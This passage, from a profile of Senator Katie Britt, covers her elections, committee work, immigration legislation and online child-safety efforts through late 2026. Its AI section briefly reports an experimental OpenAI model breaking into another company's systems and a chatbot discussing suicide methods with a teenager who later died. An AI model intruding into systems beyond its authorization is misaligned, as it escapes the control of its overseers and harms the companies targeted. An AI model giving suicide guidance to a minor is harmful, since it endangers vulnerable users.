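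These figures can't rule out a larger effect that was offset by something else. Durant's voters might have moved to Brooks if Trump had not endorsed Britt, and Taylor, who had endorsed Durant after leaving the race, did switch to Brooks. The figures also don't show what would have happened if Trump had endorsed Brooks again. But no poll in June had Brooks close, and Britt could have lost several points and still won easily. Trump most likely added a little to her margin in a race she was already going to win.

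The endorsement was no surprise, since The Hill had predicted nearly two weeks before the primary that Trump would probably support Britt if she and Brooks reached the runoff. Trump has since given it more weight than the vote counts justify. At a White House event in May 2026, described in Knowles's *Trump revisits decision to drop Mo Brooks endorsement while praising Katie Britt*, he said, "I talked to her, I endorsed her. She won in a landslide." The endorsement did come before her runoff win, but Trump left out that she had already led the primary by 100,000 votes.

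Britt carried every county except Shelby County and took at least 77 percent of the vote in every county of the Wiregrass, her home region, according to The Troy Messenger's *Britt, Allen win Republican runoffs* (2022).

### The general election

The Democratic nominee was Will Boyd, a pastor who had run for lieutenant governor in 2018. On November 8, Britt received 942,154 votes (66.6 percent), Boyd 436,746 (30.9 percent) and the Libertarian John Sophocleus 32,879 (2.3 percent), according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate, Alabama election, 2022*. Other published totals differ slightly. Britt's share was a little higher than the 64 percent Shelby won in 2016. She won six of the state's seven congressional districts and lost the seventh, the only one with a Democratic representative, by 24 points.

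Britt became the first woman elected to the Senate from Alabama. Two women, Dixie Bibb Graves and Maryon Pittman Allen, had previously represented the state in the Senate by appointment. Allen was appointed in 1978 after her husband, Senator James Allen, died, and she lost the Democratic primary in that year's special election for the seat. At 40, Britt was also the youngest Republican woman elected to the Senate. The youngest woman of either party was Blanche Lincoln, an Arkansas Democrat.

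## Committee seats and work in the Senate since 2023

Britt took office in January 2023 and within a month had seats on three committees where Shelby had served: Appropriations; Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs; and Rules and Administration. She was the only freshman senator to get a seat on Appropriations, according to Alabama Political Reporter. Shortly after her election, Mitch McConnell invited her to join his weekly leadership meetings as an adviser, as Everett (2026) noted in *Katie Britt named to TIME 100 Next list*.

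Democrats controlled the Senate in the 118th Congress (2023–24), so Britt was the ranking member, the minority party's senior member, on the Homeland Security appropriations subcommittee. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, was the chair, who calls hearings and oversees the drafting of bills. Britt and Murphy swapped roles after Republicans won the majority for the 119th Congress (2025–26).

Getting onto the Appropriations Committee was harder for Britt than becoming the top Republican on one of its subcommittees, which she did in her first year. Merlino's *Committee and Subcommittee Assignments for the One Hundred Eighteenth Congress* (2023), the official list, shows 14 Republicans on the committee and 12 subcommittees. Every Republican member except McConnell and Marco Rubio led the party's side of a subcommittee.

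Britt's seat on the Judiciary Committee began with the 119th Congress. She announced it on December 23, 2024, in *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Joins Senate Judiciary Committee*, published by her office. Some sources wrongly date the seat to 2023.

| Committee | What it controls | Her subcommittees, 118th Congress | Her subcommittees, 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Yearly spending by federal agencies | Homeland Security (ranking member); Commerce, Justice and Science; Energy and Water; Interior and Environment; Labor, Health and Education | Homeland Security (chair); Commerce, Justice and Science; Energy and Water; Labor, Health and Education; State and Foreign Operations; Transportation and Housing |
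| Banking | Banks, insurance, financial markets, housing, mass transit | Financial Institutions; Housing; National Security and International Trade | Housing (chair); Financial Institutions; a third on which official lists differ |
| Rules | The Senate's procedures and administration | – | – |
| Judiciary | Federal judges, immigration, constitutional questions | Not a member | Antitrust; Border Security and Immigration; Crime and Counterterrorism; Intellectual Property |

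The U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress* lists Britt's third Banking subcommittee as Securities, Insurance, and Investment, but her office's *Committee Assignments* lists it as National Security and International Trade and Finance. The Senate's list is probably more current, since it includes Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma, who took the seat that Markwayne Mullin gave up in 2026. It also lists Britt as a member of the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a federal body that monitors human rights abroad.

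Britt's seats on Judiciary and Appropriations complement each other on immigration, because she helps write both the law and the budget for enforcing it. She has a similar pair of seats on housing. Her office has credited her Appropriations work with bringing more than $6.9 billion to Alabama in fiscal year 2024, according to Alabama Daily News (2025), though some of that money would presumably have gone to the state's military bases and federal facilities whoever held the seat.

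### The Homeland Security dispute of 2026

The Homeland Security subcommittee drafts the department's yearly budget, which covers Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP, the parent agency of the Border Patrol), airport screeners, the Coast Guard and the disaster agency FEMA. For fiscal year 2026 Britt and Murphy negotiated a bill that both parties were ready to pass.

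The Homeland Security spending bill provided $64.2 billion, $800 million less than the year before, plus $26.4 billion for disasters and $6.3 billion for fee-funded programs. It kept ICE's funding at $10.3 billion, cut the Border Patrol's by $1.8 billion and set aside $20 million for body cameras. These figures come from *Homeland Security*, a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who had reason to stress the limits on immigration enforcement. The limits were also weaker than they look, because the Republicans' 2025 tax and spending law had already given ICE about $75 billion over several years.

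The deal collapsed in January 2026 after federal officers shot and killed two US citizens during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Democrats refused to fund the department without new rules for its agents, including tighter warrant requirements and a ban on masks. The department's funding ran out in mid-February.

Britt argued that the shutdown would hurt the wrong people. ICE and CBP would carry on regardless, she told the Senate, while airport screeners and FEMA workers paid the price. She called the Democrats' demands a "ridiculous Christmas list", which annoyed their negotiators. Murphy replied that he wished Republicans were as upset about "the children that are being traumatized right now", as Gringlas (2026) reported in *SNL mocked her as a 'scary mom.'*

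Britt had privately asked the administration about one of those children, a five-year-old boy whom officers detained in Minneapolis. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem assured her that officers had not used him to lure others, and Britt did not mention him in her public remarks. She also helped with the negotiations over new rules for agents, but her influence was limited because much of the bargaining took place directly between Democrats and the White House. By late February, the talks had made little progress.

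The 76-day shutdown was the longest in the government's history. Republicans then funded ICE and CBP separately through budget reconciliation, which lets certain spending and tax bills pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Secure America Act passed the Senate 52–47 and the House 214–212 in June, with no Democratic votes. It provided about $38 billion for ICE, $26 billion for CBP and $5 billion for unforeseen needs, according to *'Critical win': Alabama lawmakers celebrate $70 billion border security package* (Knowles, 2026).

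Britt said that ICE and the Border Patrol were now "fully funded for the next three years", which is roughly consistent with the sums. The ICE money is 3.7 times what the negotiated bill gave the agency for one year. The CBP money would cover three years of the Border Patrol's budget, which works out at about $6.4 billion a year under that bill, but not three years of CBP's whole budget, which is $18.3 billion a year.

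Republicans got the money without the new rules, and Democrats lost much of their leverage over ICE until September 2029. But Britt's subcommittee lost leverage too, since its main power over an agency comes from the agency's need for a new budget every year. She seems to have regarded this as a second-best result. At a hearing on June 2, she called the Democrats' refusal to fund the two agencies in the ordinary way "truly uncharted territory".

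As chair, Britt also used that hearing to question Mullin, who had replaced Noem as secretary, about the damage from the shutdowns. He said the department had lost roughly 8 percent of its workforce. She objected to the administration's plan to cut nearly $27 million from a center in Hoover, Alabama, that trains police to investigate computer crime. She also defended a FEMA training center in Anniston, according to Knowles's *Britt condemns ICE facility violence, defends Alabama security programs in DHS hearing* (2026).

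### The Laken Riley Act

Britt sponsored the Senate bill that became the Laken Riley Act, Public Law 119-1, the first law of the 119th Congress. Laken Riley was a 22-year-old nursing student in Georgia. José Ibarra, a Venezuelan who had entered the country illegally, murdered her in February 2024. Police had earlier cited him for shoplifting, and immigration officers had not detained him.

The law requires the government to detain certain noncitizens, mainly people who entered illegally or lack valid entry documents, if they are arrested for, charged with or convicted of burglary, theft, larceny or shoplifting, or admit to it. Senators added assaulting a police officer and any crime that causes death or serious injury to the list of offenses. The law also lets state attorneys general sue the federal government over some failures to enforce immigration law.

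Britt backed an earlier version of the Laken Riley Act in 2024, but the Democratic-led Senate never took it up. In January 2025 her bill went straight to the Senate floor, so her new seat on the Judiciary Committee mattered little. It passed the Senate 64–35, with 12 Democrats in favor, and the House 263–156. Trump signed it on January 29.

Supporters argued that the law would have kept Ibarra in custody and prevented Riley's murder. That is plausible, since he had faced a shoplifting charge months earlier. Opponents mostly objected that the law requires detention after an arrest alone. Someone arrested by mistake can be detained without a conviction or a hearing on whether they are dangerous. The government could already detain most of these people, so the law took away officers' discretion to release those who posed little risk.

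Opponents also objected to the cost. ICE told Congress it would need about $26.9 billion in the first year, far more than its annual budget. That objection became somewhat weaker in July 2025, when the Republicans' tax and spending law provided $45 billion for detention, but the objection about arrests without convictions still applies.

### The State of the Union response

Britt's best-known speech on immigration did her more harm than good. Republicans chose her to answer President Biden's State of the Union address on March 7, 2024, and she spoke from her kitchen in Montgomery. While attacking his border policies, she described meeting a woman whom traffickers had sexually exploited from the age of 12, and said Americans would not accept this in a third-world country. The woman, Karla Jacinto, had suffered the abuse in Mexico between 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. The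 journalist Jonathan Katz exposed the discrepancy within days. Britt told Fox News that she had made clear the woman was describing her childhood, and that she had not meant to suggest the abuse happened under Biden. In the speech she had given the woman's age at the time but no date or country, and most viewers would have thought the abuse resulted from Biden's policies. Jacinto objected to politicians using her story. Some Republicans also called Britt's delivery baffling or bizarre, and Scarlett Johansson parodied her on *Saturday Night Live* as a "scary mom", as Gringlas recalled.

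### Children's online safety and AI

Britt has worked on children's use of social media since her first months in office. She introduced the Kids Off Social Media Act with Democrats Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy and Republican Ted Cruz. The bill would bar children under 13 from social media and stop platforms from using algorithms to target users under 17. It went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs and Britt is not a member of. The committee approved the bill in February 2025, but it had not become law by the fall of 2026.

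As part of her case, Britt says that the rate of depression among young people more than doubled between 2011 and 2019 and that this "perfectly coincides" with the rise of social media (*U.S. Senator Katie Britt Joins The Conversation with Dasha Burns on Politico*, Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026). The timing suggests a link but can't show how much of the increase social media caused, which researchers dispute. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that minors have free speech rights and that age limits push platforms to check every user's age, including adults'.

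Her other bills are narrower. The Stop the Scroll Act, with Democrat John Fetterman, would put mental health warnings on social media. Sammy's Law, with Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner, would help parents find out about their children's dangerous interactions online. The GAME Act, with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would ban online sports gambling advertisements aimed at minors, with penalties of up to $100,000 per advertisement, according to *Britt outlines online safety agenda for kids* (Knowles, 2026).

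Britt's Judiciary seat is more useful for work on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend, partner or therapist. On September 16, 2025, her subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism held a hearing on harm from chatbots. The witnesses included Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Raine said that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with his son.

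Six weeks later, Republican Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, with Britt among the original cosponsors. As introduced, it would:

- ban companies from offering AI companions to minors
- require chatbot companies to verify users' ages by more than a self-declared birth date
- make chatbots remind users regularly that they are not human and not licensed professionals
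- make it a crime to knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide, with fines of up to $100,000

The main objection is again age verification, because to keep minors out, companies would have to collect identity documents or similar evidence from adults. Those adults may use chatbots for very private matters and would have to trust the companies to keep that data safe. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed a ban and preferred transparency and limits on manipulative design. A ban might also cut off some teenagers who find chatbots helpful, though the parents' testimony shows why Britt and her colleagues were unwilling to rely on companies' good intentions.

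The GUARD Act had not become law by August 2026, when Britt was still urging Congress to set safeguards. That month a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some on chatbots. They were likely to conflict with a package already passed by the House that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Britt is less specific about AI in general. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and some members of Congress called for new regulation. Trump said most of the warnings were overblown. Britt took a position between them in September. "There is no doubt that we must win the AI race," she said of the competition with China, but added that the systems had to be safe. She left open whether safeguards should be "an industry-led thing" or come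 from Congress, Yellowhammer News reported. She opposed a blanket moratorium on data centers but said local communities should have the final say.

That leaves open what to do if an effective safeguard would slow companies down. It is also in tension with her argument in August about chatbots, that technology companies could protect children voluntarily but had chosen not to. That argument is a reason to doubt that industry-led safeguards would work for more dangerous systems.

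### How bipartisan is she?

Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy and the Lugar Center ranked Britt as the least bipartisan senator for 2023. Their index measures how often a member's bills attract cosponsors from the other party and how often the member cosponsors the other party's bills. The ranking covered only her first year, though she had already joined Schatz and Murphy on an earlier social media bill by then. The index also does not count negotiating a spending bill with the other party, which was a large part of her job.

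Besides the online safety bills, Britt later drafted child care legislation with Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat. That relationship helped in the fall of 2025, when she helped bring Kaine to a deal ending a record-long government shutdown. He told Gringlas that she kept him negotiating when talks might have broken down and gave him a sense of what Republicans and the White House would accept.

Britt has worked with Democrats without breaking with Trump on votes. In 2025 she voted with him every time he took a position on legislation, according to Congressional Quarterly figures that Gringlas cited. Her changes to the child care tax credits became law in the Republicans' 2025 tax and spending act, which no Democrat supported. She did criticize a racist video about the Obamas posted on Trump's social media account. The 2023 ranking is therefore a poor guide to how she works now, though Democrats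 have little reason to expect her to vote against Trump.

### Standing in December 2026

Britt will probably gain seniority but lose power in January 2027. Alabama's other senator, Tommy Tuberville, won the race for governor in November, according to Stuart's *Tommy Tuberville Claims Win in Governor Race* (2026), and Republican Barry Moore won Tuberville's Senate seat, according to WAKA 8's *CAMPAIGN 2026* (2026). Once Tuberville leaves, Britt will become the state's senior senator after only four years in office. The title goes to the senator who has served longer and carries no formal powers.

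Democrats won control of the Senate in the same elections, with a 56–44 majority according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). Britt will therefore lose both of her subcommittee chairs, though she could return as ranking member on Homeland Security. Republicans will also have fewer committee seats. Any bill she wants to pass will need Democratic support, so her friendships with Democrats should become more valuable. In an interview published on December 2, she called her friendship with Fetterman a personal highlight of her time in the Senate and said she had not asked him whether he would run again as a Democrat, according to Boggioni's *Fetterman's Senate Republican pal ducks question on party switch*. Her term runs until January 2029.
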